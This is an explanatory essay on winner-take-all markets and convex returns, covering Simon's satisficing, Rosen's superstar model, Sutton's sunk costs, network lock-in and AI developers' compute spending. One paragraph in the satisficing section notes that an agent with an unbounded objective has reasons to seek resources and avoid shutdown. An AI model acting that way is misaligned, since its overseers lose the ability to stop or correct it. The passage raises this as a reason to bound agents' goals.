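# Winner-take-all markets and convex returns to being the best AI system

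## What convex returns are and why they matter for AI agents

In some markets the best performer earns far more than a rival who is only slightly worse. In economics, a market is winner-take-all when reward depends on rank and most of it goes to the top one or few. Returns are convex when each increment of quality adds more to the payoff than the one before. These ideas matter for AI agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps of their own choosing) because whoever puts an agent to work has to decide whether it should look for the best option available or stop at one that is good enough. Stopping early looks expensive if the last increment of quality brings in most of the money.

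The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, is an example of convex returns. In the final in August 2025, seven teams each entered an AI system that had to find and repair security flaws in open-source software, with no human help, for about 143 hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system from Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, came second with 219.4 points, and the system from Theori, a team of researchers in the United States and South Korea, came third with 210.7. Trail of Bits scored about 4 percent more than Theori but won twice as much money, $3 million rather than $1.5 million.

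This case is imperfect evidence. Every finalist received $2 million for reaching the final, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), so Trail of Bits won $5 million in total and Theori won $3.5 million. Points are also a rough measure of quality. Both systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large software project filled their disks, and Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits without a 16.3-point penalty for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot distinguish a weak system from one that had an outage or followed a poor strategy. Unlike in a market, a public agency set the prizes in advance.

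### The shape of a payoff

A payoff function assigns a value to every possible outcome of a choice. Here the outcome is the quality (*q*) of a product or performance, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the value is what it earns. The table gives four payoff functions that start at 0 and end at 100.

| Quality | Linear: 10*q* | Concave: 100 − (10 − *q*)² | Convex: *q*² | Step at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
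| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 64 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 84 | 36 | 100 |
| 8 | 80 | 96 | 64 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Going from 8 to 10 adds 20 under the linear payoff, 4 under the concave one, 36 under the convex one, and nothing under the step payoff.

Suppose that every two units of quality cost 15 to produce. A seller with the concave payoff does best by stopping at 6, where the profit is 39, because each further improvement costs more than it brings in. A seller with the step payoff also stops at 6, which is the threshold. A seller with the convex payoff loses money at 2, 4 and 6, makes a profit of 4 at 8, and makes 25 at 10, so it should either go all the way to 10 or not start. This is the basic reason for linking convex returns with maximizing, but it also depends on costs. If the last units of quality cost far more than the early ones, a seller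 with a convex payoff may also do best somewhere in the middle.

### Absolute quality and rank

Convex returns differ from rewards for rank, though under either a small improvement near the top can be worth a great deal. A payoff can be convex in absolute quality even without rivals. Suppose a job has twenty steps and one failed step spoils the result. A worker who gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes about 12 percent of such jobs. At 95 percent the figure is about 36 percent, and a worker who never fails finishes all of them. A client who pays per finished job therefore pays a convex return on reliability, even if there is only one worker. The economist Sherwin Rosen's superstar model also produces convex returns without prizes based on rank.

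When prizes depend only on rank, a higher score earns a team more money only if it moves the team past a competitor. Team Atlanta won the AI Cyber Challenge with 392.8 points and received $4 million, but 219.5 points would have been enough to win the same prize. The 8.7 points between third and second place were worth $1.5 million, or about $172,000 a point, while the 173.4 points between second and first were worth $1 million, or less than $6,000 a point. The prizes rose with rank but were far from convex in points, because the prize money per point was highest below the top, where two teams happened to have close scores.

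The Netflix Prize, a contest from 2006 to 2009 for a better film-recommendation algorithm, combined a step with a rank rule. A team had to beat the accuracy of Netflix's own algorithm by 10 percent to qualify for the $1 million grand prize, and only the best qualifying team could win it. Two coalitions of teams, BellKor and Ensemble, passed that threshold and had equal scores on the deciding test. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* reports that BellKor won the full $1 million because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

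Rank rewards can nevertheless look convex to a contestant who does not know how good the rivals are. Suppose there is one prize of 100 and two rivals, whose qualities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 10. A contestant of quality *q* beats each rival with probability *q*/10 and both with probability (*q*/10)². The expected prize is therefore 100 × (*q*/10)² = *q*², which is the convex column of the table. With nine such rivals, the curve is much steeper near the top, where quality 8 is worth about 13 on average and quality 10 is still worth 100.

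The result depends heavily on where the rivals are assumed to stand. If they all cluster around 5, the expected payoff climbs sharply near 5 and then flattens out, so a contestant already at 8 gains almost nothing by reaching 10. Strong competition alone therefore does not establish that the last increment raises the expected payoff most.

### Gambles and averages

The shape of a payoff also determines whether a gamble is worth taking. By Jensen's inequality, a gamble with a convex payoff earns at least as much on average as getting its average result for certain. For a convex payoff *f* and an uncertain quality *q*, E[*f*(*q*)] ≥ *f*(E[*q*]), where E means "the average of". The inequality is reversed for a concave payoff.

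Suppose one product is certain to have quality 6, while another is a gamble with equal chances of quality 2 and quality 10, which also averages 6. Under the linear payoff in the table, both earn 60 on average. Under the concave payoff, the certain product earns 84 and the gamble averages 68. Under the convex payoff, the certain product earns 36 and the gamble averages 52. The gamble does better under the convex payoff because a straight line between two points on a convex curve lies above the curve. The gamble's average payoff is the midpoint of that line, and the certain product's payoff is the point on the curve directly below it. A gamble can earn more even if its average quality is lower. Equal chances of quality 0 and quality 10 give an average quality of only 5, but an average convex payoff of 50, compared with 36 for the certain product.

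A step function is neither convex nor concave, so whether a gamble raises expected earnings depends on the product's current quality. A product of quality 4 earns nothing, so its maker should swap it for a coin toss between quality 0 and quality 8, which earns 50 on average. A product of quality 6 already earns 100, and a coin toss between 2 and 10 would reduce that to an average of 50.

This assumes the owner cares only about average earnings. Many owners don't, because losing everything hurts more than doubling their money helps, so the value they get from earnings may not be convex even when the earnings are. For example, if an owner values money by its square root, the convex column *q*² becomes *q*, and the owner is indifferent between the coin toss and the certain product.

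### Maximizing and satisficing

Traditional economic theory assumed an "economic man" who knows his options, can rank every outcome, and calculates which option scores highest on his objective. Such a decision maker is a maximizer. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people make these calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler procedure, in which the decision maker replaces the full payoff function with one that takes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory (the step in the table). He then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and, if the options come up one after another, takes the first that passes.

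In a 1956 sequel, Simon used the word "satisfice" for this, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", and argued that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimize. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above a set threshold. This can save a lot of effort. Simon tried the method on two chess positions in which the next sixteen moves, eight for each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. He looked for a clearly good position rather than the best one, and had to examine fewer than 100 variations.

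Simon recognized an objection to treating all satisfactory outcomes as equally good. A man selling his house may regard $15,000 as acceptable, which makes $16,000 and $25,000 both satisfactory, but he would surely rather have $25,000. One of Simon's replies was that a step can be a fair approximation when each extra dollar is worth less to the seller than the last, so that the true payoff is strongly concave. This reply fails when the payoff is convex. In the table, treating quality 6 and quality 10 as equally good ignores a difference of 16 under the concave payoff and 64 under the convex one. Simon did not discuss the convex case, but his reasoning implies that a satisficer would do badly there.

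His other reply is stronger. Offers for a house usually arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, so he needs a threshold whatever the shape of his payoff. In an appendix, Simon shows that the best threshold on any day is the amount the seller can expect to get by waiting and setting his later thresholds well. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. He can expect $15,000 on the last day, so that is his best threshold with two days left. With two days left, he has a 50% chance of an acceptable offer, averaging $17,500, and otherwise he can expect $15,000 by waiting. His expected price is therefore $16,250, which is his best threshold with three days left.

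This seller takes the first offer above a threshold, as a satisficer would, but he chose the threshold by maximizing. Simon used the example to show that rational adjustment can operate at different "levels". He thought that real sellers lack the information for this calculation, so they start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. More generally, he supposed that people raise their thresholds when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are scarce. A threshold can also depend on rivals. If "satisfactory" means "better than everyone else in the field", a satisficer may have to work about as hard as a maximizer.

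Simon was concerned with limited knowledge and computing power, a subject now called bounded rationality. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) discusses his 1955 paper under that heading. Some AI safety researchers are interested in satisficing for a different reason, which is to bound the agent's goal, however clever the agent may be. An agent whose objective always favors more will always have a use for further resources and a reason to avoid shutdown. Written objectives also tend to omit things that people care about, and the harder an agent optimizes such an objective, the more likely it is to damage what was omitted. An agent with a bounded goal can at least complete it. Proposals of this kind include quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options instead of taking the best. A threshold alone gives only weak protection, because an extreme option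 may meet it just as well as a modest one.

### Three levels

People discussing convex returns and AI agents often conflate three levels. A developer trains a model and sells access to it, and its payoff depends on how buyers compare that model with others. A deployer, which may be a company or a single person, uses an agent in its own business, and its payoff comes from that business. The agent itself follows a decision rule, such as taking the highest-scoring option or accepting one that scores above a threshold. A payoff can be steep at one of these levels without being steep at another.

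In the AI Cyber Challenge, the teams that deployed the systems won prizes that rose steeply with rank, but some choices of model and submission only had to be "good enough". Trail of Bits, which gained the most from a narrow margin, avoided high-end reasoning models because it believed mid-tier models are enough once people have broken a problem down well. Theori's system applied a threshold to repairs for flaws it had not yet demonstrated, waiting at least 45 minutes and checking its record on earlier repairs before submitting one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system which applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one contest whose results depended largely on which systems stayed running.

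Convex payoffs at one level may not produce maximizing at the next. The natural argument that they do is that a deployer whose payoff looks like the convex column earns little from middling results, so it prefers the agent that pushes hardest for top results, and developers who want its business train agents to do so. Each step in that argument could fail. Convex payoffs favor gambles, but an agent that gambles may not always take the highest-scoring option. A company seeking the highest possible profit may still give its agents thresholds, like the one the house seller uses. A developer could also earn a superstar's income from a model whose agents reliably stop at good enough, if customers are paying for that.

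## How small differences in quality become large differences in income

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen tried to explain a pattern he saw among comedians, classical musicians and economists. The top performers had very large incomes and earned far more than second-rank performers, although most listeners would struggle to hear more than minor differences between them. Standard models of competition explained little of this because they treat rival products as practically identical. Rosen instead assumed that buyers care about quality and that sellers can choose how many buyers to serve.

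### Rosen's model

Rosen assumed that a buyer who goes to *n* concerts, each of quality *z*, cares about the product *nz*, so two concerts of quality 1 are worth as much as one of quality 2. Each concert costs the ticket price, *p*(*z*), plus an amount *s* for the journey and the evening, which is the same however good the music is.

The buyer therefore pays (*p*(*z*) + *s*)/*z* per unit of quality. If all buyers have the same *s*, this figure must be equal at every concert that sells tickets, because nobody would go to one where it was higher. Call the common figure *v*. Rearranging gives the price of a ticket:

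*p*(*z*) = *vz* − *s*

With *v* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, a ticket for quality 1.0 sells for 0.50 and a ticket for quality 1.1 sells for 0.60. The second concert is 10 percent better, but its ticket costs 20 percent more because the buyer has to make the journey either way.

Now take a singer of quality *q* who chooses an audience of size *m*. Serving that audience costs *C*(*m*), and each further listener costs more to serve than the last, since the singer has to hire larger halls or perform on more nights. The singer's income is:

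(*vq* − *s*)*m* − *C*(*m*)

The singer earns the most by adding listeners until the last one costs as much to serve as a ticket brings in. If *C*(*m*) = *m*²/2, the last listener costs *m*, so the best audience size is *m* = *vq* − *s*, and income is (*vq* − *s*)²/2. The table shows the results for *v* = 1 and *s* = 0.5.

| Quality | Ticket price | Audience | Revenue | Cost | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
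| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

Raising quality from 1.0 to 1.1 raises income by 44 percent, from 0.125 to 0.18. The ticket price and the audience each grow by 20 percent, so revenue grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. In this example cost grows by the same factor, so income does too.

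Income is convex in quality under any cost function in which each additional listener costs more than the last. A small improvement in quality raises the ticket price at the rate *v*, and the singer collects the increase on every ticket, so income rises at the rate *vm*. Better singers have larger audiences, so the same improvement earns them more. The slope *vm* increases with quality at the rate *v*²/*C*″(*m*), which is positive because the rising cost of each additional listener makes *C*″(*m*) positive.

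The fixed cost *s* enlarges the effect but doesn't cause it. If *s* were 0, income would be *q*²/2, and a 10 percent improvement in quality would still raise income by 21 percent. As quality rises, the same increase in quality adds more income in absolute terms but a smaller percentage. Going from 2.0 to 2.1 adds 0.155, almost three times as much as going from 1.0 to 1.1, but only 14 percent of what the singer already earned.

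### What the two conditions contribute

A 44 percent gap is still much smaller than the income gap between a famous soprano and an obscure one. Rosen explained larger gaps by combining two conditions, which *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement, 2002) describes for general readers. The first is imperfect substitution, meaning that buyers do not accept more of a worse product in place of a better one. Several mediocre singers, for example, do not add up to one outstanding performance. The second is joint consumption, where one performance serves many buyers at little extra cost per buyer. Before the phonograph, the best singer most people heard was the best one in town, but recordings let Enrico Caruso reach listeners around the world.

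Joint consumption makes *C*(*m*) flatter, so the best sellers can take on many more buyers. Suppose a new technology halves the cost of serving any audience, from *m*²/2 to *m*²/4, and the extra supply pushes *v* down from 1 to 0.8. The singer of quality 2.0 now earns 1.21 instead of 1.125. The singer of quality 1.0 drops from 0.125 to 0.09, and the singer of quality 0.6 has to quit because nobody would buy a ticket at any positive price. The fall to 0.8 is an assumption, and in the full model it depends on demand, but the example shows how one technology can raise incomes at the top of a profession while forcing out the people at the bottom. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine reached a similar result with perfectly competitive markets, as Clement explains. In their model, cheaper reproduction raises all entertainers' wages at first, but further improvements crowd out the least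 efficient until the superstar has the entire market.

Imperfect substitution matters less in Rosen's equations than his prose suggests. Apart from the time a second evening takes, a buyer in the model is indifferent between one concert of quality 2 and two of quality 1. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, argues that Rosen's model does not require imperfect substitutes, since more talented people produce more, and that alone makes total earnings convex. The ticket price rises linearly with quality. In Perri's own model, imperfect substitution makes pay *per unit of work* rise at an increasing rate with talent.

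Rosen expected the price line to bend upward once buyers have different fixed costs. A busy surgeon with a high *s* would rather attend a few superb concerts than many ordinary ones, and will outbid others for the best seats. Each type of buyer's offers rise with quality in a straight line. Each quality sells to the highest bidder, so prices follow whichever line is highest, which produces a convex curve. A proof published in 2014 shows that this does not always happen. Prices can also flatten out at the top, and then the greatest talents are bought by connoisseurs, who have a low *s* because they need less time to appreciate the music. The shape depends on how many buyers and artists of each type there are.

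Rosen's argument seems sound if every buyer can choose freely among all the qualities on sale and cares only about quantity times quality. Other assumptions allow different curves of price against quality, which can change how income depends on quality. For example, if ticket prices rose only with the square root of quality and *s* were 0, the singer with costs of *m*²/2 would earn *q*/2, so income would be proportional to quality and there would be no superstar effect.

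### When the runner-up is nearly as good

Joint consumption also exposes the star to competition, because a rival who is almost as good can serve everyone cheaply too. Adler (2005) points out in *Stardom and Talent* that if several singers are equally talented, the star in Rosen's model serves the whole market but is poor, because competition pushes the price down to the average cost.

Adler illustrates the point with a simplified version of an example by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot. Two consumers would each pay up to $1 for artist A and up to $2 for artist B. If each artist can serve only one consumer, A charges $1 and B charges $2. If both artists can instead make copies at no cost, they compete for both consumers. When B charges $1.50, A can charge $0.25 and win both, since saving $1.25 is worth more to them than the $1 difference in quality. B has to lower the price to $1, sells two copies,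 and earns the same $2 as before.

The star's income in this example is the quality gap (in dollars per buyer) times the number of buyers. If B were worth only $1.10 to each consumer, the gap would be 10 cents and B would earn 20 cents in total. With a million buyers, the same gap would earn B $100,000 and A nothing. So a tiny lead can be valuable in a big enough market, but if a rival closes half of that lead, the star's income halves, even if the star's own quality has not changed.

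Adler thinks that differences in talent often don't explain differences in success. In his account, first published in 1985, people enjoy an artist more as they learn more about the artist, and they learn partly by talking with friends and reading the press. Both are easier when the artist is popular, so consumers prefer artists whom others already follow (a network effect). If several equally talented artists start out equally popular and one happens to attract a few more listeners, others switch to that artist and the lead grows. An equally talented newcomer cannot win the audience back by charging less, because a discount does not make up for having nobody to talk to about the artist. Listeners also tend to conclude that the unpopular artists deserve to be unpopular, since a fair comparison would require knowing both artists equally well.

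Borghans and Groot object that potential stars would all spend money on promotion, which would use up the star's income. Adler replies that each one would spend little, because each has only a small chance of winning. Suppose 100 equal artists compete for an income of $10 million. Each has an expected gain of $100,000 and will spend at most that much, so the winner still keeps at least $9.9 million. Together, however, the artists may spend the full $10 million.

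If Adler is right about a market, huge incomes at the top come from an early lead in popularity, and a performer who improved by 10 percent might gain nothing. Those incomes would therefore not be evidence of convex returns to quality.

### Stars without mass audiences

In *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued that winner-take-all markets had spread well beyond entertainment and sport, and that the top incomes attract too many people to compete for them. They saw this as wasteful because these people give up ordinary jobs and sometimes their education. Frank and Cook wanted the government to limit artists' pay so that stardom would be less attractive. Rosen was skeptical in his review of the book. He thought most people who chase stardom soon learn their odds and quit.

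One of Frank and Cook's examples is dentistry. The number of American dentists making more than $120,000 a year (in 1989 dollars) rose by 78 percent between 1979 and 1989, although the total number of dentists fell slightly and their average earnings barely grew. A dentist treats one patient at a time, so joint consumption cannot explain this. The cause may be the growth of cosmetic dentistry, for which patients will pay much more for the best work.

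*A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) shows that superstar incomes can arise without either of Rosen's conditions. Qualities are perfect substitutes, so a product five times as good sells for exactly five times the price. Serving more buyers gets steadily more expensive, and no seller has a large share of output. Revenue is still convex in quality, as in Rosen's model, because better sellers charge more and sell more. This holds as long as costs do not rise too quickly with quality.

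In one of Perri's numerical examples, five stars of quality 5 compete with 75 ordinary sellers of quality 1. Each star sells 2.5 units at $5, and each ordinary seller sells half a unit at $1. The stars make up 6 percent of the sellers and take 62.5 percent of the revenue. The top 5 percent of artists took a similar share of American concert revenue in 1982, 62 percent, and their share had risen to 84 percent by 2003. Perri chose the example's numbers with the 1982 figures in mind, so the match does not test the model.

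In the model, only large differences in quality produce large differences in income. A star with five times the quality earns 25 times the revenue, but one with 10 percent more quality earns only 21 percent more. Perri accepts Adler's objection and concludes that the best-known claim of the superstar literature, that small differences in quality bring large differences in earnings, may not hold. The objection is strong for markets with a close runner-up, though it understates how much a thin margin can earn from millions of buyers.

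### Tiny differences among chief executives

*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, a 2008 paper by Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier, models how firms compete to hire chief executives. In the model, an executive's talent raises the firm's value by a certain percentage, so the same talent is worth more dollars in a larger firm. An executive can run only one firm, so the best one goes to the largest firm, which can outbid the others.

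"Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?" ranks chief executives by talent and estimates that replacing number 250 with number 1 would raise the firm's value by only 0.016 percent. Yet number 1 earns over 500 percent more than number 250. For a firm worth $50 billion, 0.016 percent is $8 million, so the board will pay for the difference. A larger firm increases the value of a small difference in talent, as a larger audience does for a singer. The pay gap also reflects differences in firm size throughout the ranking, because each executive's pay must match what the next firm would offer.

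Gabaix and Landier inferred differences in talent from pay and firm size, assuming that a competitive market sets executives' pay. If boards overpay their executives, they will have counted some of the excess as talent. Proponents of the rival "skimming" view argue that executives do use their power over boards to get overpaid. Gabaix and Landier reply that this view, taken literally, would mean that the average American chief executive steals about 80 percent of his pay. They also show that if a few firms start to overpay, competition can spread the increase to the rest.

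In the basic version of the model, pay grows in proportion to the value of large firms. This fits the United States from 1980 to 2003, when both increased sixfold. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat checked the relationship in later years in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*. From 2007 to 2009, firm value fell by 17 percent and pay by 28 percent. From 2009 to 2011, firm value rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent. This is good evidence that pay follows firm size, at least in direction. It is much weaker evidence that the differences in talent are real, since pay could follow firm value for other reasons, such as boards using the share price as a guide.

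### A test from early television

A better test would change the size of the market while holding talent constant. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, found such a case in the arrival of television in the United States. Before television, a successful entertainer typically played to a few hundred people. Early stations mostly filmed live and near their own antennas, so a new station gave local entertainers a much larger audience but not entertainers elsewhere.

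Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on 722 local labor markets and five groups of workers: actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. He compared the change in incomes in places that got television stations with the change in places that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effects of permanent differences between places and of national trends. The results could still be biased if stations opened where entertainers' incomes were about to rise anyway. The government's rollout plan makes this less likely because it ranked places by fixed characteristics such as population.

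A station raised the share of local entertainers earning enough to be in the top 1 percent of American wages from 4 percent to 8 percent. The number between the 95th and 99th percentiles grew by about half, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Jobs between the 25th and 90th percentiles became scarcer, and low-paid jobs became more common. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13 percent in places that could receive a signal, with a standard error about half that size. In the example with halved costs, the top also gains while the middle shrinks and some performers leave.

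Koenig also checked places whose stations were blocked in 1948, when the regulator found an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licenses for four years. Entertainers' top incomes in those places did not change. New stations also had no effect on the top incomes of local doctors, engineers and managers. The effect on entertainers disappeared after the videotape recorder arrived in 1956 and filming moved to national centers.

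The study gives strong evidence that a larger market can make incomes at the top much more unequal. It does not measure how much better the winners were, so it cannot show that a small lead in quality was enough. Television could also have sped up the snowballing popularity that Adler describes. Koenig has some evidence against pure luck. Of the 1950 television stars he could trace, about 60 percent were already in the top tenth of earners in 1940, and less than 5 percent were in the bottom tenth. But an entertainer with a high income in 1940 may have been talented, already popular, or both.

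### Conditions for a superstar market

For a small lead in quality to bring a much larger income, a market should meet most of the following conditions.

1. Buyers cannot get the same result from a larger quantity of something worse. In *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), a summary of the television study by the American Economic Association, Koenig says that there are no superstar effects where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good person.

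2. The best seller can serve many buyers cheaply, or can work on something very large. Recorded music meets the condition in the first way and the chief executive of a huge firm in the second. Dentists meet it in neither way, so a top dentist needs a wide lead in quality.

3. The work is indivisible, so that each job or buyer goes to one seller. Autor (2026), in *Superstars & Mediocrities*, a set of lecture slides, gives chief executives, doctors and entertainers as cases where an employer cannot combine many workers into one "super-worker". A buyer who can split the work among several sellers has less reason to pay extra for the best one.

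4. The runner-up stays behind. If rivals catch up and can also expand cheaply, the price falls toward cost and the star keeps the audience without the income.

5. Buyers can tell who is better. In a 1988 model by Glenn MacDonald, artists differ in how often they perform well, and only a track record reveals this, so newcomers earn less than proven artists. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and mediocrities*, argues that high incomes in entertainment and management may reflect the difficulty of discovering talent more than a real shortage of it. If buyers go by popularity instead, the returns are to being popular.

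6. The seller can collect the gain. One estimate cited by Perri put Michael Jordan's value to basketball teams other than his own at $53 million in the 1991–92 season, through attendance and television revenue. His presence was worth that much to teams that did not pay his salary.

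## Fixed costs, network effects and when one seller takes a market

A superstar earns more than the runner-up by being better, but one seller, or a few, can also take most of a market when no product is better than the rest. Competing may cost so much that only a few firms can afford it, or network effects like those in Adler's account of stardom may favor whoever gets ahead first. So a large market share is poor evidence that the last small gain in quality is worth a lot.

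### Sunk costs that grow with the market

A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back by leaving the market. If entering costs a fixed amount, a larger market should support more firms. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why it often does not. In some industries, firms win customers by spending more on advertising or research. A larger market makes those customers worth more, so every firm spends more, and the cost of staying in the market rises with the market's size. Sutton called these costs endogenous because the firms' own competition determines them.

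In a simple version of his model, buyers spend a total of *S* and look for the most quality per dollar. Each of *N* equal sellers competes by choosing how much to produce, and keeps *S*/*N*² after production costs. Suppose first that entry costs 1 and nobody can change the product's quality. Sellers keep entering until *S*/*N*² = 1, so a market with *S* = 100 supports 10 sellers and one with *S* = 10,000 supports 100.

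Now suppose each seller chooses its quality, and each extra 1 percent of quality adds about 4.5 percent to what the seller spends on it, *F*. Entry stops when *S*/*N*² = *F*. Sellers stop improving their products when the last improvement costs as much as it brings in, which happens when 4.5*F* = 2*S*(*N* − 1)²/*N*³. Substituting the first equation into the second eliminates *S* and gives 4.5 = 2(*N* − 1)²/*N*, so there are four sellers whatever the size of the market.

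| Buyers' total spending | Sellers if quality is fixed | Sellers if they compete on quality | Quality spending per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 400 | 20 | 4 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 | 625 |

The four sellers have equally good products, and none makes a profit after paying for quality. A seller that made its product 10 percent better than the others would keep 46 percent more from its sales but spend 54 percent more on quality. A market can therefore have few sellers and huge budgets but still give poor returns.

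Sutton argued that an industry has a minimum level of concentration, though he did not claim to predict the exact number of firms. He looked for this minimum in 20 food and drink industries across six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, the minimum fell as the market grew. In heavily advertised ones, such as soft drinks and breakfast cereals, it stayed well above zero. His *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) extended the argument to research and added an exception. An industry can spend heavily on research and still have many firms if buyers want different things and research on one product does little to improve the others.

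### The cost of training and serving a model

AI developers can improve a model fairly predictably by spending more on the computing power (compute) used to train it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite estimates that spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled each year, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra took $130 million of compute in 2023. They argue that if training costs grow faster than the market, the number of developers it can support will shrink toward one. But the market was growing too, and they could not say whether it or training costs would grow faster.

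Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since published figures that give a partial answer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, from an estimated $1.20 billion or more to an estimated $5.93 billion or more. Revenue rose fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion. Anthropic's market thus grew faster than its spending on quality, which on its own would leave room for more competitors. But Anthropic is only one developer, the year was exceptional, and a shortage of compute held its spending down.

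Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. That is low enough to produce large economies of scale, but it is not negligible. Anthropic says that customers wanted more than its compute could supply. In such a shortage, some buyers have to go elsewhere, so even the company with the best model cannot take the whole market.

So far the expense has not kept out every newcomer. Korinek and Vipra count 16 developers that by November 2024 had passed the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three of a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. These cases fit Sutton's model reasonably well, since in it anyone willing to match the leaders' spending can catch up, but they do not show that many firms could keep matching that spending.

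### Anthropic's compute commitments

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the table of contractual obligations was still blank. In a report on TechCentral.ie, the news agency AFP counted at least $417 billion in commitments to rent chips and servers among the deals described elsewhere in the filing.

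Anthropic filled in the table on November 2 with a total of $895.4 billion. On November 10 it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 30, 2027. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was about $17 billion, so those payments are slightly more than a year of sales at that rate.

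Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it does not use, but can end its contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from March. About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under contracts without fixed amounts.

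The contracts also differ somewhat from the spending Sutton described, in which firms sink money into quality. Anthropic is renting capacity that can either train a new model or serve customers with an existing one. The capacity used to serve customers is closer to an ordinary production cost, except that Anthropic has committed to paying for it years in advance. If demand is lower than expected, another company might take over some of the chips. This would be harder with Google's chips than with Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them, according to a rating agency's analyst in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

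Such commitments may discourage entrants, because a company that has to pay for its capacity anyway will keep selling at prices that would make others withdraw. But they could also ruin the company that made them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these commitments with Anthropic's sales contracts, many of which let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Past spending also doesn't protect a developer for long. AFP reports that over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

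A newcomer would need to raise similar sums. Lenders have financed chips and data centers for Anthropic based on its promised payments, with conditional backing from Broadcom and Google. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* concludes that financing is therefore unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for frontier models. It may still be the limit for a company without such backers.

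### How an early lead locks in

Network effects can concentrate a market even if entry is cheap. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modeled buyers who care about how many others will use the same product. Suppose two identical messaging services compete for 100 people, and each person values a service at $5 plus 10 cents for every user they expect it to have. If everyone expects the whole group to join service A, A is worth $15 to each of them and B only $5, so they all join A and their expectation comes true. B would win in the same way if everyone expected the group to join B.

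If the users of A and B could message each other, both services would be worth $15, and it would no longer matter which one is larger. Katz and Shapiro concluded that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while their smaller rivals tend to favor it.

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how chance can decide which product takes a market. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice between products A and B. Suppose half of them value A at 10 and B at 7, while the other half value A at 7 and B at 10. Each earlier buyer of a product adds 1 to its value. One possible run goes as follows.

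| Buyer | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 10 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 14 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 8 | A | 15 | 9 | A | 4 |
| 9 | B | 13 | 12 | A | 5 |

Buyer 9 prefers B but chooses A because of its lead. Every later buyer also chooses A, so the market has tipped. On average it takes only 16 arrivals for one product to get four buyers ahead, and B was as likely to win as A. Once A leads by 20 buyers, B would have to be worth over 17 more than it was at the start to attract even the buyers who prefer it.

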